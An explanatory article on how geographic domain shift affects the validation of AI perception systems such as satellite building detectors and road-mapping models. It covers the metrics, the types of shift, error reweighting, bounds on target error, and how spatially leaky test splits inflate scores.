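# Geographic domain shift and the validation of AI perception systems

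## What a validation score says about other places

Geographic domain shift is a difference between the places that supplied an AI system's development data (the source region) and the place where people use the system (the target region). The difference may lie in the data themselves or in how the data relate to the right answers. It particularly affects perception systems, which turn sensor data such as images, radar or lidar (laser ranging) into statements about the physical world, for instance that a patch of a satellite image is a building. These systems have to interpret roofs, soils, vegetation and roads, all of which vary from place to place.

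Developers support their claims about such a system through validation, which means gathering evidence that it works well enough for a stated use under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), borrows its definition from an international quality standard, which describes validation as objective evidence that a system meets the "requirements for a specific intended use or application". The terms are still unsettled, and NIST asked readers how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation when it published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). But the standard defines validation in terms of an intended use, and mapping buildings in one country is a different use from mapping them in another.

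### A building detector, from training to score

Suppose a mapping agency in country A develops a system to outline every building in satellite images of the country. It works well, and a relief organisation asks to use it in country B, which has no map of its buildings. *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues, 2021) shows what developing such a system involves. It describes how Google Research built one for Africa, using images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres of ground.

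The work starts with annotators, who outline buildings by hand according to rules. Sirko and colleagues had annotators ignore grain stores and other small outbuildings inside a compound, leave out enclosure walls, and use a separate "dense building" label where they could not see where one house ended and the next began. The labels treated as correct therefore depend partly on conventions written with certain kinds of settlement in mind.

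In training, a neural network receives the images and gives each pixel a confidence between 0 and 1 that it belongs to a building. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many rounds to bring these confidences closer to the annotators' labels. To identify individual buildings, the software keeps the pixels above some confidence threshold and treats each connected patch of them as one building.

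The developers tune the detector by comparing variants on labeled images that the network has not trained on, and use the results to choose the threshold, the length of training and other settings. Machine learning practitioners call these images the "validation set", an unfortunate name because tuning is part of building the system, whereas validation is a check on the result. The developers then run the finished detector on a test set of images that should have played no part in training or tuning, and compare its outlines with the annotators'. Sirko and colleagues had 99,902 training images, each covering a square 300 metres on a side, and 1,920 test images containing 80,672 buildings.

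### How the score comes about

Comparing outlines requires a rule for when a prediction counts as correct. The usual one rests on overlap, and *SpaceNet* (2018), a series of public competitions in satellite image analysis, set the bar at an intersection over union of at least 0.5. A predicted building that clears the bar is a true positive, one that fails is a false positive, and a real building without a valid prediction is a false negative. The common metrics follow from these counts:

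- Accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions.
- Precision is true positives divided by all predicted buildings, or the share of reported buildings that are real.
- Recall is true positives divided by all real buildings, or the share of real buildings that the detector finds.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
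- Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the area that they cover together.
- Mean average precision (mAP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, averaged over all object classes. The form mAP@0.5 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, and mAP@0.5:0.95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

Suppose the test images of country A contain 1,000 buildings, and the detector reports 900, of which 720 are correct. Precision is 0.80, recall 0.72 and F1 about 0.76. Accuracy in the strict sense is of little use here, because nobody can count the non-buildings that the detector correctly ignored. Accuracy can be computed over pixels instead, but most of an aerial image is background, which *Automatic Pixelwise Object Labeling for Aerial Imagery Using Stacked U-Nets* (2018) gives as a reason to prefer IoU. If buildings cover 5%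 of the pixels, a detector that never reports a building is 95% accurate. Discussions of transfer between places usually use "accuracy" loosely to mean whichever of these scores a study reports.

The overlap rule also makes the score depend on the size of the buildings in the test area. The smallest buildings in the African images are about six pixels, or three metres, across. If the detector draws such a building at the right size but a metre and a half to one side, IoU falls to 0.33, and the error counts as one false positive and one false negative. The same displacement on a building 20 metres square leaves IoU at 0.86, so the detection clearly counts as correct. Scores will therefore tend to be lower in a country of small houses than in a country of large ones, even if the detector places its outlines equally well in both.

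### What the number estimates

Developers who report a validation score seldom state the assumption behind it, which is that the test cases and all future cases are independent draws from the same probability distribution *P*. Each draw is a pair (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an image and *y* the correct outlines for it. If the assumption holds, the average score on the test set approaches the average score on future cases as the test set grows, and the margin of error can be calculated. With 400 independent cases and 80% of them correct, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or two percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. Four times as many cases would halve the interval's width.

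That precision applies only to *P*. Another thousand images from country A narrow the interval around the detector's performance there but leave the uncertainty about country B unchanged. (Even the interval for country A is too narrow, because images of neighbouring places are not independent, as the discussion of test splits explains.) Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for such shifts, that most widely used machine learning datasets have training and test data from the same distribution. A high score on such a dataset is evidence about new cases from that distribution.

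"The same sort" often covers less than it seems to. Koh and colleagues treat a distribution as a mixture of domains, here for example towns and villages, each with its own weight. If the detector gets 85% of cases right in towns and 60% in villages, it will score 80% on a test set that is four-fifths towns and 65% on one that is four-fifths villages. Sirko and colleagues had to choose such a mixture. Most random locations in Africa contain no buildings, so they sensibly selected 47 regions of interest with a blend of rural, medium-density and urban areas, including informal settlements and refugee facilities. Their overall score therefore describes that blend rather than the average square kilometre of the continent.

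NIST's *New Report* of February 2026, on statistical models for AI evaluation, names two quantities that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of test items. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar items, and its margin of error is larger because it includes the uncertainty from which items happened to be in the test. The report covers language models, but the distinction readily applies to images. For the detector, benchmark accuracy is performance on the agency's test images and generalized accuracy is performance across the places in country A that those images represent, so neither measures performance in country B.

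### From a score to a claim about another country

That the detector will work in country B is a further claim. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, calls this kind of step from observed to unobserved cases a projection, and uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why it needs its own evidence. Any set of observations fits several generalizations. If buildings in country A have bright rectangular roofs and stand on dark soil, the detector's successes there fit both "it recognises buildings" and "it recognises bright rectangular roofs on dark soil". The two descriptions agree on every test image but predict different results in a country of thatched roofs on pale sand. More test images collected by the same rule may never show which description is correct. The problem is easy to miss because both countries have "buildings", so the score seems to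 apply to both.

Reynolds lists four kinds of evidence that can support a projection, and each has a counterpart for the detector. The relief organisation can label a sample of images from country B and test the detector on them. The developers can vary a feature they suspect matters, such as roof material, and see whether the score changes. They can draw on background knowledge of how the two countries build. Or they can repeat the test in several other countries that are new to the detector and see whether its performance holds up in each. Reynolds does not accept a bare assertion that source and target are similar.

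If country B lies across a river from country A and has the same houses on the same soil, the score may well carry over, and knowledge of the houses is evidence in Reynolds's sense. But that evidence covers only the differences someone thought to check, and a detector can depend on features of the image that no person would notice. With a labeled sample from country B, people can test the detector without knowing which differences matter, which is a strong reason to prefer such a sample where anyone can get one.

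NIST's *Measure*, a US government playbook of suggested actions for organisations that test AI systems, also recommends measuring performance in conditions similar to those of use, documenting how the test setting differs from the place of deployment, and recording the limits of generalization. According to the playbook, reliance on local evaluations "will be necessary". Sirko and colleagues noted in 2021 that earlier studies of building detection had mostly covered particular cities or countries, which left it unclear how well the methods would work over wider areas.

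### Place, time, sensor and attack

Geography is one of several reasons a model may perform differently in use than it did in testing. A detector may lose accuracy in country A itself because suburbs spread and roofing materials change. NIST's playbook uses the term "drift" for this kind of change, in which the environment evolves until a system no longer meets the assumptions of its design. A new sensor changes the image even when the ground stays the same. At four metres per pixel, for example, a three-metre hut is smaller than a single pixel. NIST's risk framework treats deliberate attacks such as adversarial examples (inputs crafted to cause errors) and data poisoning (tampering with training data) as security problems. Attacks differ in kind from geographic shift because an attacker chooses inputs that make the model fail, while roofs in country B look as they do for reasons unrelated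 to the detector.

In practice these changes occur together. The relief organisation will use the detector some years after the agency collected its training images, on whatever satellite images it can get of country B, and in a war the people on the ground may have reasons to disguise what they build. The changes also occur together in research data. *GeoFormer* (2026), a model that estimates building heights and footprints, was tested in the South Korean city of Suwon, where both the urban form and the sensor conditions differed from those in training. One of the satellite datasets in the collection of Koh and colleagues uses different years for training and testing and also compares regions. Labels can change at a border too. For the training data of *GlobalBuildingAtlas* (2025), a worldwide building map, the outlines for Chinese cities came from one dataset and those for the rest of the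 world from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain.

A single comparison between an old score and a new one does not show how much each of these causes contributed to the loss. Developers can separate some of them by changing one thing at a time. They can isolate the effect of time by testing on recent images of country A from the original satellite, and the effect of the sensor by comparing images of country A from two satellites in the same month. The relief organisation needs this breakdown less, because it will face all the changes at once and has to know their combined effect.

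### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is a model's accuracy in the source region minus its accuracy in the target region. If the detector reaches an F1 of 0.80 in country A and 0.60 in country B, the gap is 0.20. The comparison is fair only if the metric, labeling rules and confidence threshold are the same in both regions. A single number can also hide a change in the type of error. Precision of 0.9 with recall of 0.6 gives an F1 of 0.72, and so does precision of 0.6 with recall of 0.9. In the first case the detector misses four houses in ten, while in the second it misses fewer but sends a relief team to more houses that do not exist.

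Koh and colleagues raise a deeper difficulty. The gap mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the target region. Their example is a model that counts wheat heads in photographs of fields: where wheat grows more densely the heads are harder to tell apart, and a model that had trained on those very fields would also do worse there. To isolate the shift they recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing the training data. Suppose that a second detector, trained on as many images of country B as the original had of country A, reaches 0.70 in country B. Then the gap of 0.20 splits in two:

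0.80 − 0.60 = (0.80 − 0.70) + (0.70 − 0.60)

The bracket containing 0.80 reflects how much harder country B is, and the other reflects the performance lost by training in country A. Local training data could recover that loss but would not make country B any easier. The second detector needs many labels from country B, though, and people often borrow a detector because they lack those labels. As a compromise, Koh and colleagues train on a mixture of source and target data where they have enough of both, and test on the target alone.

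The split matters a good deal for choosing a remedy, but the plain gap is more useful for deciding whether to use the detector as it stands, because the relief organisation will get an F1 of 0.60 whatever the cause.

How large is the gap for real systems and real pairs of places? Measuring it requires labels from the target region, so it matters whether anyone can predict it without them, from the images alone or from the model's own confidence. Because labeling takes time and money, someone also has to decide how much evidence a developer or buyer must show before the system is used in the new place.

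## How a change of place alters the data

Moving a detector from country A to country B can change the images it receives, how common the things in them are, and which answers count as correct. Probability notation helps to keep these changes apart. The distribution of images *x* and correct answers *y* in a region factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(x) describes how often each kind of image occurs, and P(y | x) gives the right answer for a particular image, as a probability where the image leaves room for doubt. P(y) describes how common each class is, and P(x | y) what members of that class look like. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses these factors to define the standard types of shift:

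- Covariate shift means that P(x) differs between source and target while P(y | x) stays the same.
- Label shift means that P(y) differs while P(x | y) stays the same.
- Concept shift means that P(y | x) differs, in the strict definition with P(x) unchanged.

A move between real places usually combines all of these changes. Different fields also use the terms differently. For example, *A Sentinel-2 multi-year, multi-country benchmark dataset for crop classification and segmentation* (2022) uses "concept drift" for a crop whose colours differ between regions, which is a change in P(x | y) in the notation above.

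### Materials, light and viewing angle

Roofs and soils give the plainest examples of covariate shift. Houses built of natural materials can blend into the ground around them, and Sirko and colleagues list them among the hard cases in rural and desert Africa. Detectors also make the opposite error, typically by reporting rocks or vegetation as buildings. Sirko and colleagues obtained 0.9 million images from Google Maps' internal evaluation, each centred on something a detector had reported as a building, and about one in eight of those centres was not a building. In *GBSS* (2024), a building dataset that covers six continents, the African images mostly show low, simple rectangular buildings in compact clusters, the Asian images show more complex shapes, and the North American images commonly have grassland or flat terrain in the background.

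A detector can respond to such differences in ways its developers did not intend. *High-Resolution Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2* (2023), which uses images from a European satellite programme, shows a model that gives higher confidence to lighter roofs and has trouble with desert buildings and small buildings among trees. The evidence is a set of illustrative images without error rates, but roof colour and tree cover do vary by country.

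Haze and the position of the sun change the recorded colours even where the ground is the same. Developers can counter some of this variation with little effort. Sirko and colleagues randomly altered brightness, hue, saturation and contrast during training, and found that this helped with hazy and badly exposed images.

Viewing angle is harder to imitate because it changes the geometry of the image. If a satellite views the ground at an angle θ from the vertical, the roof of a building of height *h* appears displaced from its base by roughly *h* × tan θ. At 40° the displacement is about 2.5 metres for a three-metre hut and 25 metres for a 30-metre tower, so the same angle distorts a city of towers far more than a village. *SpaceNet MVOI* (2019), a dataset with 27 views from angles between −32.5° and 54°, tested leading models on angles absent from their training data, and they generalised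 poorly. This matters particularly to relief organisations because the first images after a disaster are often more than 40° off the vertical.

Covariate shift mainly affects the network layers that turn pixels into features such as edges and textures. Features that separate roofs from soil in country A may not do so in country B. The rule that connects images to answers stays the same, so a detector that had learned it for every possible image would need no correction, but real detectors learn it only for images fairly similar to those in their training set.

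### Rare targets and false alarms

Label shift can spoil a detector's alarms even if the detector handles each kind of image exactly as well as before. Suppose it classifies image tiles by whether they contain a building. Its recall is 0.90, and its false-positive rate is 0.01, meaning that it raises an alarm on 1% of empty tiles. In a farming region 10% of tiles contain a building, and in a desert 0.5% do. For 100,000 tiles in each region, the results are:

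| | Farming region (10%) | Desert (0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles with a building | 10,000 | 500 |
| Correct alarms | 9,000 | 450 |
| False alarms | 900 | 995 |
| Precision | 91% | 31% |
| Accuracy | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

Accuracy rises while more than two alarms in three become false. With π for the share of tiles that contain a building, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, the formulas are:

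precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

accuracy = rπ + (1 − f)(1 − π)

The detector is right about 99% of empty tiles but only 90% of tiles with buildings, so its accuracy is higher in a region with more empty tiles. Its precision is lower there because false alarms come from empty tiles, and the desert has 199 of those for every tile with buildings. When fewer than about 1.1% of tiles have buildings, most alarms are false. To restore 91% precision in the desert at the same recall, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of about 22.

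The desert figure is plausible: when Sirko and colleagues sampled 100 million images across Africa, more than 90% contained no buildings. Overall accuracy can also hide a loss when a model is actually tested in a new region. In *BELDE* (Çağlar and Temizel, 2026), one model trained on European land cover lost six points of pixel accuracy in South Korea but 25 points of class-averaged F1.

The most common street trees also vary by region in *The Auto Arborist Dataset*, which covers 23 North American cities. Models score higher where class frequencies in the training and test data are more alike. But cities with similar trees probably also have similar climates and streets, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of label shift.

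The learned features remain useful under pure label shift. What goes wrong is the last step, which turns scores into decisions, because the scores have the source region's class frequencies built into them. Kluger, Wang and Lobell (2021), in *Two Shifts for Crop Mapping*, give the example of a classifier trained where wheat is much commoner than barley. It will call borderline fields wheat even in a region where barley is the safer guess. The correction multiplies the score of each class *k* by a ratio of class frequencies and then picks the class with the highest result:

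P_source(k | x) × P_target(k) / P_source(k)

Suppose 70% of the source fields are wheat and 30% are barley, and the target region has the reverse. The correction multiplies each crop's score by its target share divided by its source share. A field that scored 0.6 for wheat and 0.4 for barley then gets 0.6 × 3/7 ≈ 0.26 and 0.4 × 7/3 ≈ 0.93, or 0.22 and 0.78 after rescaling, so the prediction changes from wheat to barley. This requires the target region's overall crop statistics, which governments often publish, but no labeled fields from the region.

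This correction is optimal only if each crop looks the same in both regions and the classifier has learned those looks properly. In practice, growing seasons move or lengthen, and crops peak at different levels of greenness. Kluger and colleagues therefore add a second correction. They use the target region's crop statistics to calculate what its average measurements would be if each crop looked as it does in the source region. They then subtract the difference between the observed and expected averages from every field's measurements. This assumes that the region affects all crops alike. In Occitanie in southern France, the two corrections together reduced misclassifications by between 2.8% and 42.2%, depending on which department supplied the training data. In western Kenya, the reductions were 6.6%, 28.4% and 42.7% for three training regions. Because the benefit varies so much, a user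 would still want some local labels to measure it.

### When the same roof or field has a different answer

Concept shift often comes from differences in definitions. *How accurate are existing land cover maps for agriculture in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (2023) compared 11 maps and their definitions of cropland. The Copernicus land cover map assigns woody perennial crops to forest or shrub, while the ASAP crop mask includes all permanent crops, including trees. A model trained on the Copernicus definition will label a coffee plantation as forest or shrub, which is wrong for anyone who uses the ASAP definition. Moving a model between countries has the same effect where national agencies define cropland differently. The building detector could have the same problem, because Sirko and colleagues told their annotators to ignore grain stores, which another agency may want to include.

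The right answer can also change under a fixed definition if it depends on something the image does not show. *Generating Material Maps to Map Informal Settlements* (2018) identifies roof materials from the spectrum of satellite pixels to find settlements such as Kibera in Nairobi. Sheet metal may be good evidence of an informal settlement there but poor evidence in a district where farmers roof ordinary houses and barns with it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, count such unrecorded factors among the causes of concept shift. One remedy they suggest is to look for additional inputs that make the relation stable again. For roofs, these might be street layout or population density.

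Ground-level photographs have the same problem. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of Jumbo, the name of one supermarket chain in Chile and a different one in the Netherlands. A system that identifies businesses from shop signs would need to match that name to a different company in each country.

Concept shift changes which class a set of features indicates. The network may extract every feature of the coffee plantation correctly and still assign the wrong class, and more training data from the source region only reinforce the error. Users cannot detect the error from the network's confidence score either, because the image looks just like those in the training data.

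### Backgrounds and subtypes

Research on everyday photographs has identified two changes in P(x | y), the appearance of a class. One is context shift, a change in what surrounds an object. Prabhu, Selvaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?*, write it as P_source(c(x) | y) ≠ P_target(c(x) | y), where c(x) is the part of the image irrelevant to the task, roughly the background. In their photographs from North America and Europe, most toothbrushes are in bathrooms. In those from Asia, Africa and South America, the surroundings vary much more. A network trained on the bathroom pictures can reduce its training error by treating tiles and a sink as signs of a toothbrush, but those signs are missing when the toothbrush is somewhere else. Prabhu and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction,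 and found that in many wrong predictions those parts were background. These examples show that the problem exists, but not what share of all errors it causes.

Background is often a legitimate cue. Sirko and colleagues told their human annotators to use paths, clearings and shadows to distinguish round thatched roofs from trees. A detector that has learned to use the same cues will do well until it is used in a place where sand covers the paths.

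Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, separate the surroundings from the object itself:

P(x, y) = P × P(object | y) × P(y)

They call a change in the middle factor design shift, as when castles or candles look different in Asia and the United States. Balancing the classes removes differences in P(y), but accuracy gaps of 12.9 and 15.4 points remained on their two benchmarks. The formula requires background and object to be independent within a class, which is a considerable simplification because the two often change together. For example, thatched houses tend to stand on dirt tracks and apartment blocks on paved streets.

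The other change is subpopulation shift, in which the mixture of subtypes within a class changes. In the photographs used by Prabhu and colleagues, brooms make up a much larger share of "cleaning equipment" in the target set than in the source set. The class may be equally common in both regions, in which case correcting for label shift would change nothing. The model can still fail, because the boundary it has learned around the class may exclude subtypes that were rare in training.

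To measure the shift, Prabhu and colleagues grouped the images of each class into clusters with similar features and compared the regions' shares of each cluster. Among the 40 classes with the largest shifts, a larger shift tended to go with a larger loss relative to a model trained in the target region, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.39 on two datasets. These correlations are moderate, and software inferred the subtypes because nobody had labeled them.

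### Reweighting errors from the source region

If only the mixture changes, source data are enough to predict the error in the target region. Suppose 90% of the buildings in country A have metal roofs and 10% have thatch, and a building detector misses 5% of the metal roofs and 40% of the thatched ones. It misses 8.5% of buildings overall. In country B, 30% of buildings have metal roofs and 70% have thatch, so the detector should miss 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40% = 29.5%.

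Importance weighting generalizes this calculation. Each labeled source case gets a weight *w*(x) that reflects how much commoner its kind is in the target region:

error_target = average over source cases of w(x) × error(x), with w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

A metal roof gets the weight 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 and a thatched one 0.7/0.1 = 7. The formula works because multiplying p_source(x) by *w*(x) gives p_target(x), so the weighted average counts each kind of image in proportion to how often it occurs in the target region. Nobody can list all the kinds of real images and their frequencies, so a common substitute is to train a second classifier to distinguish source images from target images. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, its odds that an image comes from the target region estimate *w*(x).

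Large weights make the result imprecise. If the source test set has 400 buildings, only 40 are thatched, and these account for 28 of the 29.5 percentage points. The standard error is then about 5.4 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 19% to 40%.

More data from country A would narrow that interval, but would not help with roofs that country A does not have. Suppose 20% of the buildings in country B have earthen roofs, 24% metal and 56% thatch. For earthen roofs p_source(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there are no source cases to reweight. The other two types contribute 0.24 × 5% + 0.56 × 40% = 23.6%. The true miss rate lies anywhere between 23.6% and 43.6%, depending on how many earthen roofs the detector misses. Rescaling the weights to add up to one gives 29.5% again, which assumes that the detector misses earthen roofs at the average rate for the other two types.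 This situation is likely to be common because developers tend to train on regions rich in data and deploy in regions with few samples, as *OT on the Map* (2026) points out.

Importance weighting also fails under concept shift. If country A counts coffee plantations as forest and a model labels 98% of them forest, its error on them is 2%. Importance weighting estimates the same 2% error for plantations in country B, whatever the weight. But if country B counts plantations as cropland, the true error there is at least 98%. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) explains that the guarantees for importance weighting assume that P(y | x) is the same in both regions.

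Cai and colleagues take account of both failures in a method for explaining a loss after someone has measured it. They need some labels from the target region, though fewer than it would take to train a new model. They define a "shared" distribution of images, proportional to p_source(x) × p_target(x) / (p_source(x) + p_target(x)), which gives most weight to images that are common in both regions. The change in error then splits into three parts:

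- the rise in error from all source images to the shared images, judged by the source region's answers, which is large if the target has more of the images that were already difficult
- the difference on the shared images between the target's answers and the source's, which is the effect of concept shift
- the rise in error from the shared images to all target images, judged by the target's answers, which reflects images that were rare or absent in the source

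Reweighting the training data may be enough if difficult but familiar images dominate. If concept shift has a large effect, the model needs new labels or new inputs, and if unfamiliar images dominate, those images need labels. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between familiar and unfamiliar images is somewhat arbitrary. The effect of concept shift can be measured only on images common to both regions, because the source region has no labels to compare for the others.

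### A bound on the target error

Can unlabeled images from country B at least limit how bad the error there could be? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind, for tasks with two classes. For any model *h* from a family *H*, such as all networks of a given design:

error_target(h) ≤ error_source(h) + ½ d + λ

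The divergence *d* measures how differently the models in *H* behave on the two sets of images. Take any two models and count how often they disagree in each region. Half of *d* is the largest difference between those two rates that any pair of models can produce. It requires only images, since it compares models with each other and never with the correct answers. The joint error λ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single model in *H* can achieve:

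λ = min over h in H of [error_source(h) + error_target(h)]

The proof compares *h* with *h**, the model that achieves this minimum. The target error of *h* is at most that of *h** plus the rate at which the two models disagree in the target region. This rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source region by at most ½ d, and their disagreement rate in the source region is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

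Estimating *d* from finite samples adds another term to the bound, which grows with the complexity of *H*. With a million images per region and a complexity (VC dimension) of one million, this term is about 21. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing. For large networks, it is useful mainly for showing what transfer depends on. A large divergence also does not prove that a model will fail, because the bound is only an upper limit on the error.

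The joint error, λ, is the more serious obstacle. Suppose the images from countries A and B are identical, and plantations make up 20% of them. Country A counts plantations as forest and country B counts them as cropland. A model that is perfect in country A has no source error, and the divergence is zero, but the model is wrong on 20% of cases in country B. The bound accounts for this through λ, which is 0.20 because any single model must be wrong about each plantation in one country or the other. If country B used country A's definition, λ would be zero but the images would be the same, so no calculation on the images alone can distinguish a perfect transfer from one that fails on every plantation.

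Ben-David and colleagues expected the labeling rules of two domains to differ little in practice. Their examples came largely from language, where a word that is a noun in one kind of text is a noun in most others. There is less reason to expect such consistency in land cover and settlement types. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), earlier work neglected the joint error because it assumed the error was insignificant. That paper instead estimates it with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions for the target images, treated as correct. In the plantation example, the pseudo-labels would be "forest", and the estimated joint error would be zero.

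Later versions of the bound replace λ with the average difference between the two regions' labeling rules. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this difference is not well defined for images that occur in only one region, such as those of earthen roofs. They propose instead to pair each source image with similar target images and compare the labels within each pair. This measure is well defined even when the regions have no images in common, but it needs labeled data from both.

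*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise concludes that measuring the joint error usually requires some labels from the target. The relief organisation could estimate the divergence from satellite images alone, but it would have to label some of the images from country B to learn anything about λ. With those labels it could calculate the detector's error in country B and would no longer need the bound.

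## How test data from familiar places inflate the score

Developers who have no labels from country B can hold back some of their own data to stand in for an unfamiliar place. Whether this is a fair test depends on how they divide the data. A common choice is a random split of one pool of images into training and test sets. Both sets then cover the same places, and most test images are close neighbours of training images.

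### Why neighbouring images are near-copies

Spatial autocorrelation is the tendency of nearby places to resemble each other more than distant ones. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, note that it occurs at every scale from microhabitats to continents. Statisticians measure it with a semivariogram. They take pairs of places a distance *h* apart and calculate half the average squared difference in some quantity *z*, such as tree cover:

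γ(h) = ½ × average of (z(s) − z(s + h))²

For autocorrelated data, γ is small at short distances and rises until it levels off at a distance called the range. When two places are farther apart than the range, data from one are almost no help in predicting data from the other.

Suppose the mapping agency in country A cuts one large satellite image into square tiles and randomly assigns 80% of them to training. A tile away from the edge of the image has eight neighbours, of which 6.4 on average are training tiles. The chance that none is a training tile is 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000. Almost every test tile therefore borders a training tile that shows the same kind of houses on the same soil, under the same sun and haze. Some buildings straddle the line between two tiles, so part of a building can be in the training set and the rest in the test set.

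A test like this measures how well the detector works in the gaps between places it was trained on. The detector can do well there partly by memorising local peculiarities, which doesn't help in country B, where it has no training tiles nearby.

Clustering also makes the margin of error look smaller than it is. If the test images come in groups of *m*, such as *m* images per town, and ρ is the correlation between the results for two images from the same group, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent images. With 400 independent images and 80% of them correct, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 84%. If the 400 images come from 20 towns, 20 from each, and ρ is 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large. The images then give as much information as about 83 independent ones, and the interval runs from about 71% to 89%.

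### What each split can support

Developers can instead split the data by place or by event. *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* (Farajpoor and Narimani, 2026) sets out which claims each kind of split can support. The table covers the four splits that matter most for a change of place.

| Design | What the developers keep apart | What the score supports | What remains untested |
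|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual images | Performance on more images from the same places | New places and new events |
| Spatial block | Contiguous blocks of land | Performance at some distance from the training data | Greater distances, and whatever all the blocks have in common |
| Held-out region | A whole city, province or country | Transfer to that region | Regions that differ from it |
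| Held-out event | Every image of one flood, fire or other event | Performance in a new event | New terrain, if earlier events struck the same area |

Blocks have to be large compared with the range of the autocorrelation. In a square block 10 kilometres on a side, 64% of the area lies within two kilometres of the edge, where a test tile may still resemble training tiles just across the boundary. Some developers therefore leave out a strip of data around each block.

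A region counts as held out only if it played no part in tuning or choosing the model. If the developers try 20 versions of the detector on country C and keep the best, they have fitted it to country C a little, and the score there is no longer a clean test. Even a properly held-out region or event is only one case. Farajpoor and Narimani point out that many papers tested on the same held-out flood do not amount to tests on many floods.

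### Road maps and familiar streets

The difference the split makes is clearest in online mapping, a task in automated driving. The software uses a car's cameras, and sometimes lidar, to draw the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around it without a stored map. Most research uses two public datasets. nuScenes has 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, covering about 5 square kilometres, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 drives in six US cities, covering about 17 square kilometres.

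The creators of both datasets divided them by time, which makes sense for detecting other road users because the traffic is different on every drive. But the cars returned to the same streets, where the lane markings were the same. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples in nuScenes lay within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the shares were 45.0% and 41.9%. (Here "validation" is used in the machine learning sense, meaning data for tuning.) *StreamMapNet* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024), using a different count, found that more than 85% of the validation locations in nuScenes also appeared in the training set.

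Lilja and colleagues made two new kinds of split. The near split puts different streets from the same cities in each part, with a similar mix of residential, commercial and industrial areas. The far splits hold out whole cities or districts in turn. The researchers retrained published models on each split and scored them by mean average precision, here on a scale of 0 to 100. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the true line is below a threshold, and the final score averages over thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres.

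The table gives Lilja and colleagues' results for four camera-only models. The original and near columns are test scores, and the far columns are averages over the held-out folds.

| Model | nuScenes, original | nuScenes, near | nuScenes, far | Argoverse 2, original | Argoverse 2, near | Argoverse 2, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 24.0 |
| MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 14.9 | 62.1 | 48.2 | 41.8 |
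| MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 |

When these models were tested on other streets in the same cities, their scores fell by 37 to 47 points on nuScenes and by 8 to 14 on Argoverse 2. A version of MapTRv2 with lidar added still fell from 65.8 to 20.1 on nuScenes. Testing in new cities lowered the Argoverse 2 scores by another 6 to 10 points. The far column for nuScenes covers only new districts of Singapore, not a new city, because Boston and part of Singapore stay in the training data each time. None of the splits tests a move to a new country.

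Harder streets are unlikely to be the main reason for the lower scores on the near test, because the mix of areas, weather and times of day is similar. Another experiment suggests that the model memorises streets. Lilja and colleagues trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, with a similar number of training steps. Its test score rose from 72.7 to 87.5 on the original split, but only from 26.2 to 26.9 on the near split. The extra frames mostly show the same streets from positions a few metres apart, which helps a model memorise those streets but helps little on others. Adding the validation streets to the training set enlarged it by only about a fifth, but raised the near score to 28.7.

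The predicted maps fit this explanation. A model trained on the original split drew a lane divider hidden behind trucks and a side road that was not visible in any camera image. Lilja and colleagues acknowledge that in some such cases the model may have inferred the hidden line from the width of the road.

The new splits left the ranking of the models much the same but changed some conclusions about their design. For example, the MapTR paper had found a method called GKT to be the best for "lifting", the step that converts camera images into a view from above. On the near split of nuScenes, GKT scored 19.0, below BEVFormer at 20.6 and LSS at 21.0. On Argoverse 2, LSS was the best of the three on the original split and the worst on the near split. The differences are only a point or two, so the choice of method probably hardly matters.

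Depth supervision, in which the model also learns to estimate how far away things are, added 3.2 points on the original split of nuScenes, but only 0.6 on the near split and nothing on the near split of Argoverse 2. A developer who relied on the original split would have overrated the technique.

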